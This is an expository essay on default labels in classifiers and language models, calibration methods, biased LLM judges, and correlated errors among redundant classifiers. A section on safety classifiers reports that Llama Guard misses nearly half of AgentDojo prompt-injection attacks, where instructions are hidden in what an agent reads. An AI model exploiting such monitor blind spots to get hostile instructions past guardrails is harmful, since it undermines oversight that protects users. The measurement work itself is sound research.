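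Training on balanced data has to remove most of this preference on familiar images. If a network gives one of $K$ equally common labels to a share $G_{\max}$ of the images, its accuracy can't be higher than

$$1 - \left(G_{\max} - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

A network that labeled 60% of a balanced set of road images "empty road" could be at most 60% accurate. B is 95% accurate on its balanced test images, so it can't give any label to more than 25% of them. It labels 21.5% of them "empty road". In the experiments, networks with stronger initial preferences took longer to lose them, and their accuracy improved more slowly.

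No such limit applies to animals, because a more even spread of labels wouldn't improve B's accuracy on them. An initial preference might therefore survive on unfamiliar images after it has disappeared on familiar ones. Francazi and colleagues didn't test this, as they studied untrained networks and how those networks progress on familiar data. Someone with access to B's training data could train several copies from different random starts, recording which label each copy gives most often before training. If the animals collected in a different label for each copy, and that label matched the one recorded before training, the random start would be a better explanation than class frequency, which is the same for every copy.

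## Default labels in language models used as classifiers

An image classifier such as B can return only the labels that its last layer scores. A language model instead takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To use it as a classifier, we write a prompt that ends where the label should go and choose the label word with the highest probability.

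Suppose a language model classifies roads as "clear" or "blocked" from written descriptions of road-camera images. The prompt contains a few descriptions with their correct answers, then the new description, then "Road:". If the model assigns a probability of 12% to "clear" as the next word and 8% to "blocked", the other 80% is spread over words that aren't labels. We ignore those words and rescale the two label probabilities to 60% and 40%, so the answer is "clear".

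Such classifiers take little effort to build because the model isn't retrained. But the labels are ordinary words, and the model may assign one a higher probability than the other regardless of the description.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three reasons why GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, defaulted to certain labels. It favoured labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words. When the prompt contained four labelled film reviews, changing only their order could move its accuracy on new reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The third reason resembles reversion to label frequencies, but it involves how often the words appear in everyday text.

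### The content-free test

Zhao and colleagues measure the preference by asking the model to classify nothing:

1. Keep the prompt as it is, but replace the new input with a text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Read the probabilities of the labels and rescale them to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues average the results for "N/A", an empty input and a placeholder for a missing word.
3. For each real input, divide every label's probability by its content-free probability, and return the label with the largest result.

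They call this contextual calibration. If $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ is the content-free probability of label $y$, the corrected answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{cf}}(y)}.$$

Suppose the road model gives "clear" 75% when the description is "N/A", and 60% when a fallen branch lies across one lane:

| | Clear | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 75% | 25% |
| Fallen branch | 60% | 40% |
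| Fallen branch, after division | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled | 33% | 67% |

The correction reverses the answer. The branch made "clear" less likely than it was with no information, so the description was evidence for "blocked". With two labels, the division only moves the threshold, in this case from 50% to 75% for "clear". It can't change how the model ranks descriptions by how likely they are to show a blocked road.

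In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive when it was presented as a film review. The correction often helped a lot. On one set of news articles, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, though, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

The method assumes that an input without content should get an even split. If three quarters of the images show clear roads, 75% "clear" is the right answer to "N/A", and dividing by it will produce too many "blocked" labels. Someone might still want the extra "blocked" labels because missing a branch is worse than a false alarm, but then the reason for the correction is the difference in harm between the two errors.

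### Content-free inputs that have content

The choice of content-free text also affects accuracy. On a film-review test where GPT-3 was 66.5% accurate, correcting with the word "the" raised accuracy to 69.1%, "N/A" to 74.2%, and a string of random letters to 79.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many good choices exist, but the ten-point range suggests that some of these texts affect the labels.

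Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, confirmed this with GPT-J, an openly available model. Correcting with "N/A" tilted its answers on sentiment tasks towards "positive", while correcting with random English words did not. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse case, where the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans towards "yes". Random words also failed to correct the bias on this task.

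Fei and colleagues found a larger problem in the subject matter of the texts. They asked GPT-J to label tweets "hate" or "neutral", using a dataset with nearly equal numbers of each. Random English words produced no preference, but random words from the tweets themselves gave "hate" a probability of 95%. They measure this domain-label bias as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\,p(y \mid \text{random English words}) - p(y \mid \text{random words from the dataset})\,\big|,$$

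which is about 0.45 here. A model with this bias labels most tweets "hate", including harmless ones on the same subjects.

The proposed remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled texts, as many as an average text contains. It repeats this 20 times, averages the resulting label probabilities, and divides each input's label probabilities by these averages, as before. The table shows average macro-F1 scores on three Twitter tasks (hate, irony and offensive language). Macro-F1 combines the precision for each class with the share of that class that the model finds, then averages the results over the classes.

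| Model | Examples in the prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples, the older correction made both models much worse. On the hate task, changing the label names to "X" and "Y" also avoided domain-label bias, but "hate" and "neutral" worked best after the new correction removed their bias.

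Estimating the default from the texts to be classified is risky because most of those texts may really belong to one label. The risk is especially high for batch calibration, which estimates the bias as the average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs (*TriCalRAG*, 2026). Suppose a storm has blocked most roads, and the road model's average for "blocked" that day is 80%. A description with a 70% probability of "blocked" then gets 0.70/0.80 = 0.88 for "blocked" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.50 for "clear", so the correction reverses what was probably the right answer. A filter for harmful messages could fail in the same way during a coordinated attack.

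Labels with more tokens also tend to get lower probabilities, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adjusts each label's probability for length before calibrating. Length can matter even for single-word labels. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) lists "clean" and "toxic" among the pairs that some models split into different numbers of tokens.

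### Measuring the preference across many tasks

A correction can raise accuracy and still leave much of the preference in place. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore measure the preference directly, in two ways. The first uses probabilities. They average the model's probabilities over labelled inputs, giving each true class equal weight, and compare the average $\bar{p}(y)$ with an even split over the $K$ labels:

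$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\,\bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

If the road model's averages are 65% "clear" and 35% "blocked", its score is 0.15.

The second measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), uses the answers. It compares the accuracy on each class, $\text{acc}_y$, with the overall accuracy:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_y (\text{acc}_y - \text{acc})^2}.$$

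If the road model correctly labels 95% of clear roads and 45% of blocked ones, and the two are equally common, its overall accuracy is 70% and its RSD is 0.25/0.70, or 0.36.

With two labels, RSD reflects the direction of the errors, because every misclassified input from one class gets the other label. With more labels, RSD can be 0 despite label attraction. A and B are both 95% accurate on every class, so both have an RSD of 0, even though half of B's wrong answers are "empty road". B's BiasScore would also be low, at 0.015, if its average probabilities match how often it returns each label.

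Reif and Schwartz tested ten models, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of five Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models, on 279 tasks. With two examples or none in the prompt, all the Llama 2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6. More examples helped, but only up to a point. These are averages with eight examples:

| Model | RSD, basic | RSD, instruction-tuned | BiasScore, basic | BiasScore, instruction-tuned |
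|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.088 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.064 | 0.085 |

An RSD of 0.4 is still large. With two equally common classes and 70% overall accuracy, it means the model is right on 98% of one class and 42% of the other.

Instruction tuning lowered RSD but raised BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz take this as a sign that subtler bias persists in the tuned models. Part of the increase may be noise, because they calculated BiasScore from only 32 inputs per task. A two-label model that is always certain, and right 60% of the time on both classes, would average a BiasScore of about 0.07 by chance. A less confident model would score lower, so BiasScore may have risen partly because instruction tuning made the models more confident.

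The corrections had mixed results. Contextual calibration gave little or no benefit and often increased the bias of instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. Fine-tuning on 16 examples improved performance and RSD but increased BiasScore.

Reif and Schwartz also propose a correction that uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes each example in turn, has the model label it using the others, and estimates the default from the resulting probabilities. With 8 or 16 examples, this left less bias than any other method, but the RSD was still considerable. The correction probably works better because ordinary examples resemble the real inputs more than "N/A" or a jumble of words does.

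### Preference for a meaning, a letter or a position

When the labels are "A" and "B", a model's preference for one can't come from what the labels mean. Reif and Schwartz looked separately at 18 tasks with interchangeable labels like these, such as multiple-choice questions. Models were usually less biased on these tasks than on the full set, but RSD stayed fairly high. Instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples were often more biased on these tasks than on the full set.

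Rearranging the options can show whether a model prefers a meaning, a letter or a position. Suppose the road model sees "A: clear" followed by "B: blocked" and answers A. If we swap the words and the model now answers B, it is following the meaning. If it still answers A, it is following either the letter or the first position, and printing option B above option A will show which. With a content-free input in the original order, the model would give A a high probability in all three cases, so that test can't distinguish them.

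A judge is a language model that assesses the output of other models. It often has to pick the better of two answers, and its choice can depend on which one comes first, though ideally it would not. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how often judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The small Qwen3-1.7B did so in 32.0% of cases, and the more accurate MiniMax models in 11.7% to 14.7%. If one answer in each pair is better, one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts is wrong at least 7% of the time, averaged over both orders. The rate doesn't show whether a judge favours the first answer or the second, so an analyst should also count how often it picks each position.

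### Default labels in newer models

Default labels still occur in the raw scores of models much newer than GPT-3 and Llama 2. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown" equally often. The 9B model gave "unknown" the highest score on 999 of 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, and its accuracy was 33.3%.

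They then added a constant to each label's score, chosen so that the three labels came out about equally often on a separate set of unlabelled problems. Accuracy rose to 60.2%. The correction fixed 371 answers and spoiled 102. In this example the right answer is "true":

| | "True" | "Unknown" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
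| After the correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

The scores are logarithms of probabilities. Because the same constants apply to every problem, the information about the logic must already have been in the model's scores, hidden by its preference for "unknown". But the method relies on knowing that the three answers are equally common. It also scores fixed answers without letting the model reason first, so a model that writes out its reasoning may have a much weaker default.

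### Judges that accept too much

When a classifier has two labels, its accuracy on each one shows the direction of its errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

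Accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The last column is calculated from that share:

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, at the limits above | 96% | 25% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at finding bad feedback but ranked last in accuracy, behind a judge that never rejects anything. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise warns that if most of an AI agent's actions are harmless, a program that predicts risky ones can be very accurate and still miss much of the risk.

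The examples in a judge's prompt can cause errors of this kind. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt, each of which ended in "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject). People accepted 56.5% of the same 200 answers.

| "Yes" among the examples | Accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
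|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The older finding about frequent labels holds here in only one direction. A majority of "Yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, but a majority of "No" examples had no such effect. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards "Yes", so the "No" examples only cancelled this out. But with balanced examples it accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on this dataset, which doesn't suggest such a bias. The result also depends on a single set of examples with a "Yes" majority, which had a different mix of question types, so other sets could give a different result.

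### Safety classifiers that err in both directions

A content-safety classifier labels a message "safe" or "unsafe", often so that a chatbot can refuse the unsafe ones. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe messages that it labels "unsafe", and its miss rate is the share of unsafe messages that it labels "safe". Recent measurements don't show a consistent tendency toward either false alarms or misses across these classifiers.

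*AICompanionBench* (2026) found many false alarms when general-purpose models judged conversations between people and AI companions. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% of the harmless conversations, GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 6% to 8%. A version of the small Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate, 3%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is a good judge, because a model that labelled every conversation "safe" would have no false alarms.

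Individual words can trigger false alarms, much as they led to the "hate" labels in Fei and colleagues' experiment. The XSTest benchmark checks for this with harmless requests that contain alarming language, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 4% false-alarm rate for its own classifier on these requests, so a classifier can largely avoid this error.

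Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, makes the opposite error on unfamiliar kinds of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested it on a hand-picked set of violations and on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads:

| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked violations | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 46% | 10% |

The miss rate tripled while the false-alarm rate barely changed. The paper attributes this to categories of harmful content that only partly cover what can go wrong with an agent. The attacks are shifted inputs, since "unsafe" is still the correct label for them, and Llama Guard labels nearly half of them "safe". This looks like a default label, but the hidden instructions may simply resemble ordinary text. A content-free test would help distinguish these explanations.

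Classifiers also differ in which errors they make on the same test. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss models made the fewest errors on unsafe requests but had the highest false-alarm rates on safe ones. The experiment added harmless Wikipedia articles to the prompt, as a system that looks up documents before answering might do. Of the verdicts that changed on unsafe requests, 72% changed from "unsafe" to "safe". On safe requests, where that change is a correction, the average was about 67%. The added text therefore reduced false alarms but increased misses. Testing a safety classifier only on bare requests could underestimate how many unsafe requests it will miss when documents are added.

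## When several classifiers choose the same wrong label

One way to guard against a classifier's errors is to run a second classifier on the same images and compare the labels. If the labels differ, a self-driving car, for example, can slow down. If both classifiers return the same wrong label, the comparison won't reveal the error.

Suppose each channel mislabels 5% of pedestrians and the two err independently, so both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of pedestrians. If they have the same wrong-label distribution, the chance that their wrong labels match is the collision probability, which is 0.25 for A and 0.65 for B. Two channels like A agree on a wrong label for 0.06% of pedestrians, and two like B for 0.16%. The gap is wider for "empty road", the most dangerous label, which two channels like A both return for 0.014% of pedestrians and two like B for 0.16%, eleven times as often.

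Concentration makes matching errors more common only when both channels favour the same wrong label. When A and B are both wrong, they give the same label about 24% of the time, no more often than two channels like A would. If B's partner favoured a different label from B, calling 80% of its misclassified pedestrians "sign" and spreading the rest as thinly as B does, only about 11% of their joint errors would match.

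### Inputs that are hard for every channel

In practice, channels seldom err independently, because the fog that hides a pedestrian from one camera system usually hides it from the other. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a channel mislabels image $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its average over all images. Even if the two channels err independently on each particular image, the chance that both are wrong is

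$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \overline{\theta^2} = \varepsilon^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if all images are equally hard. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is hard to see, and each channel mislabels half of these and none of the others. Each channel still has an error rate of 5%, but both are wrong on 2.5% of pedestrians, ten times as many as before.

Adding a third channel and taking a majority vote helps much less than we might hope:

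| Three channels | Right label wins | Wrong label wins | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like A, independent errors | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Like B, independent errors | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Like A, shared hard images | 95% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Like B, shared hard images | 95% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

When all three channels fail on the same images, the vote labels 95% of pedestrians correctly, the same as a single channel. Voting is still somewhat useful, because the lack of a majority is a sign that something is wrong. Three channels like A produce no majority for about two thirds of the pedestrians they fail to recognise, and three like B for fewer than a third.

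Even these figures are based on the assumption that the wrong label doesn't depend on the image. But B labels all its misclassified night pedestrians "empty road" and only half of its misclassified day pedestrians. Two channels with this pattern would agree on 73% of their joint errors instead of 65%. In the extreme case, which a single classifier's confusion matrix can't rule out, two channels could spread their errors as evenly as A and still agree on every joint error, because each hard image leads both to the same wrong label.

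Software engineers met the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter selects the majority output. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method relies on independently written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, who quotes the conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that several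 of them failed on the same input far more often than expected.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts this with hardware, where spare parts work well because physical wear makes parts fail independently. Two identical brake sensors, for example, will wear out at different times. A classifier's errors are more like design faults, which every copy shares, so two copies of B give every image the same label. The question is becoming practical again for software because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with them.

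### Comparing the errors of two classifiers

Error consistency measures whether two classifiers fail on the same inputs. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their accuracies, it is Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement:

$$\text{EC} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = p_a p_b + (1-p_a)(1-p_b).$$

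For the two channels with shared hard images, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 95% and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 90.5%, so error consistency is 0.47. With independent errors it would be 0. The result is the same for A and B because the wrong labels don't enter the calculation.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, therefore propose two further measures. Misclassification Agreement uses only the inputs that both classifiers mislabel. It applies Cohen's kappa to the labels themselves:

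$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde{p}_o - \tilde{p}_e}{1 - \tilde{p}_e}, \qquad \tilde{p}_e = \sum_j a_j b_j,$$

where $\tilde{p}_o$ is the share of joint errors with matching labels, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the shares of joint errors that each classifier labels $j$. Consider 100 pedestrians that two channels both mislabel:

| Labels from each channel | How the choices relate | Matching labels | Expected by chance | MA |
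|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 "empty road", 20 "cyclist" | Independent | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 80 "empty road", 20 "cyclist" | Same on every image | 100 | 68 | 1 |
| 99 "empty road", 1 "cyclist" | "Cyclist" on different images | 98 | 98.02 | −0.01 |

Misclassification Agreement thus measures only the agreement beyond what would be expected from both classifiers favoring the same wrong label. This is useful for studying how classifiers work but dangerous as a measure of redundancy. In the last row, both channels label 98 of 100 pedestrians "empty road", yet the score is slightly below zero. If both channels always returned "empty road", the score would be undefined.

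The correction is also incomplete when the test includes several classes, because the measure pools their joint errors. Suppose two channels have B's confusion matrix and choose labels independently within each class. Their labels match on 53% of joint errors, but we would expect only 32% from the pooled shares, so Misclassification Agreement is about 0.31. All of this agreement comes from both channels confusing the same pairs of classes. For two channels like A, whose wrong labels barely depend on the true class, Misclassification Agreement would be only 0.06. To isolate agreement about individual images, we would have to calculate the expected matches separately for each true class.

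The other measure from Xu and colleagues, class-level error similarity, compares wrong-label distributions instead of individual answers. For each true class $i$, it takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classifiers' distributions, which is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint between them. It then adds these up, weighted by the number of errors $w_i$ that the two classifiers make on the class:

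$$\text{CLES} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i w_i\,\text{JSD}_i}.$$

All three pairs of channels in the table score 1, because the distributions match within each pair. The score can be computed from old confusion matrices, even if the classifiers saw different images. But the weights in the printed formula are counts, so the score depends on the number of test images. For A and B, the weighted sum is about 90 bits and the similarity is 0.01 (leaving out the small prior that the method adds to each row). Ten times as many images with the same shares would reduce the similarity to 0.001.

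*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) uses two versions of the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The class-wise version compares how each classifier's errors divide among the true classes. It is 0 for A and B, since both make 50 errors on every class. The inter-class version compares all the off-diagonal cells, each divided by the classifier's total number of errors. For A and B it is about 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1.

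| Measure | Needs the same images | Detects a shared attractive label | Detects agreement on individual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Yes | No | Only on right or wrong |
| Share of joint errors with matching labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, mixed with attraction |
| Misclassification Agreement | Yes | No, subtracts it | Yes, mixed with class association |
| Class-level error similarity | No | Yes | No |
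| Class-wise Jensen–Shannon distance | No | No | No |
| Inter-class Jensen–Shannon distance | No | Yes, mixed with which classes fail | No |

The most direct measure of undetected errors for a pair of channels is the share of *all* inputs on which both return the same wrong label. The other measures help explain that share.

### People and machines on shifted images

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Tuli and colleagues compared people with a ResNet, which builds its features from small neighbouring patches of an image, and with Vision Transformers, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The transformers erred more like people according to error consistency and the class-wise distance, but the ResNet did according to the inter-class distance. The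 transformers failed on more of the same images as people than the ResNet did, but their wrong labels were less like people's. Tuli and colleagues grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 categories, partly because collecting enough human answers for the full matrix would be difficult. But 16 categories still leave 240 kinds of error to count, so the inter-class result is probably the noisiest of the three.

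Xu and colleagues also found that error consistency and Misclassification Agreement often diverge. They compared people and networks on 14 sets of altered images. Pairs of networks made the most similar errors, and pairs of a network and a person usually made the least similar ones. This suggests that a human reviewer may be a better backup for a network than a second network is, at least on images that the person can still recognise.

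More recent networks are much more accurate on shifted images, but their errors are not noticeably more like people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur even in training sets collected from the whole web. One replaces small tiles of a picture with other pictures of a similar colour, and another covers the object with stickers. The study tested 58 models, and 19 people classified distorted images into 16 categories in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that cuts the image into bent vertical lines. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work with older models.

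Li and colleagues conclude that the best models use different strategies from people. That is plausible, but a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. If a model is right on 90% of images and a person on 60%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of images. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 58%, so error consistency can't exceed 0.29, even if the person also gets wrong every image that the model does. Some of the low values may reflect this gap in accuracy. The study also doesn't compare the wrong labels, so it doesn't show whether people and models mistake the object for the same sticker in the images with stickers.

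A second problem is that two distortions at "level 3" may not be equally hard. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) replaces such levels with a scale based on human accuracy. It converts accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, subtracts the average for undistorted images from the average for distorted ones, and divides by the standard deviation for undistorted images. If people's accuracy fell from about 95% to 73%, and that standard deviation were 0.5, the score would be −3.9. The undistorted images and 65 distortion conditions fell into four groups by score, from normal images to an "extreme" group in which people were only guessing.

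In the group with mild difficulty, people often chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues call such cases "false leads", meaning that the distortion hides the right object and suggests a particular wrong one. As distortions got stronger, people's agreement about the wrong label fell faster than their agreement about which images were hard, and in the extreme group almost none of either remained. Low contrast was unusual in that, even when it was severe, people failed on much the same images but rarely chose the same wrong label.

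Some images misled models and people in the same way, so a human reviewer won't catch every error of this kind. Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks such as ResNets were more human-like than transformers under mild distortion but less so under stronger distortion. No model's errors resembled people's as closely as people's errors resembled each other's. However, Xu and colleagues ranked models by the average of error consistency and Misclassification Agreement, so a high rank can come from failing on the same images as people, choosing the same wrong labels, or some of both.

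### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions make coincident errors easy to count, and language models have answered a great many of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards and calculated how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Random wrong answers |
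|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but people who write test questions usually try to include a tempting one. If one wrong option on each Helm question received 75% of the errors and the other two received 12.5% each, two independent models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. Tempting options alone could therefore explain the average agreement on Helm.

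Kim and colleagues used a regression to relate agreement to the properties of each pair of models. On HuggingFace, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and having the same basic architecture added 7.6, with accuracy held constant. Tempting options can't fully explain these differences, because the questions were the same for every pair. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 also gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

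More accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation above average accuracy will agree about 13.5 points more when wrong than two models of average accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, but faulty answer keys could contribute. Suppose 3% of the questions have a wrong key and both models answer them correctly. These count on the leaderboard as joint errors with the same answer. They make up a tenth of the joint errors if both models are marked wrong on 30% of the questions, but half if both are marked wrong on only 6%.

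Matching errors also distort the results when one model judges another. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, the model it assesses is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 55%. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, it accepts 64% of the model's answers, four points too many. If they gave the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions, it would accept 60%, which happens to equal the model's true accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The judges underrated more accurate models, sometimes rejecting their right answers.

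### Correcting for tempting options

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to correct for some wrong answers being more attractive than others. They had 38 models answer each question from ten benchmarks five times, giving up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), is the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong.

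For the baseline, they leave out the two models under test and calculate how often two wrong answers to the same question match among the other 36. If $\bar{h}$ is the average match rate and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates, the expected agreement is

$$\text{CWA}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{h} \cdot \frac{p_i p_j}{1 - (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that both answers are wrong, given that at least one is. The final score compares observed with expected agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. If both models err 20% of the time and $\bar{h}$ is 0.6, the expected agreement is 0.067. An observed agreement of 0.20 then gives a score of 0.14, close to the study's average.

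So models still agreed on wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts. But the fraction in the formula assumes that the two models fail independently. Suppose they fail on exactly the same 20% of the questions, and their wrong answers match no more often than other models' do. Their agreement is 0.6 and the score is 0.57, although they share no preference for a particular wrong answer beyond what all models share. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines joint failure with the choice of answer. We could separate the two by comparing the models' match rate with $\bar{h}$ on only the questions that both get wrong.

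Tieman and Markou also tested whether the way models write predicts which pairs fail together. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and they used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts had in common. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share many phrases or sequences. They then removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character occurred. The fifth of pairs with the most different texts had an average agreement score of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the fifth with the most similar texts. The relation held on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was fairly weak (average partial rank correlation −0.22, interval −0.31 to −0.12). They didn't test whether choosing models with different writing makes a group of models more reliable.

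### A vote among fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among fifteen models on 305 four-option questions, each with one correct answer. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

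Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models' errors are "shared misconceptions" and that majority voting doesn't help. Their 87% figure is hard to interpret because they give no chance baseline. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong answer, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and a question that two models missed would average 67% even if both chose at random among the three wrong options.

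The vote did better than their conclusion implies. The fifteen models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and voting beat that average by about ten points and outperformed eleven of the models. It lost to the best model partly because the many weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. But if fifteen models of average accuracy made their errors independently, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time. That the vote fell short of this is good evidence that the models failed on the same questions, whether or not they chose the same wrong answers.

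The 98.4% is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer to nearly every question. If fifteen people each guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Shared training or a tempting option

Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test appear to be faulty. Two of the ten hardest required a document that the models didn't have. One offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Models could fail together on questions like these even if they shared no training data.

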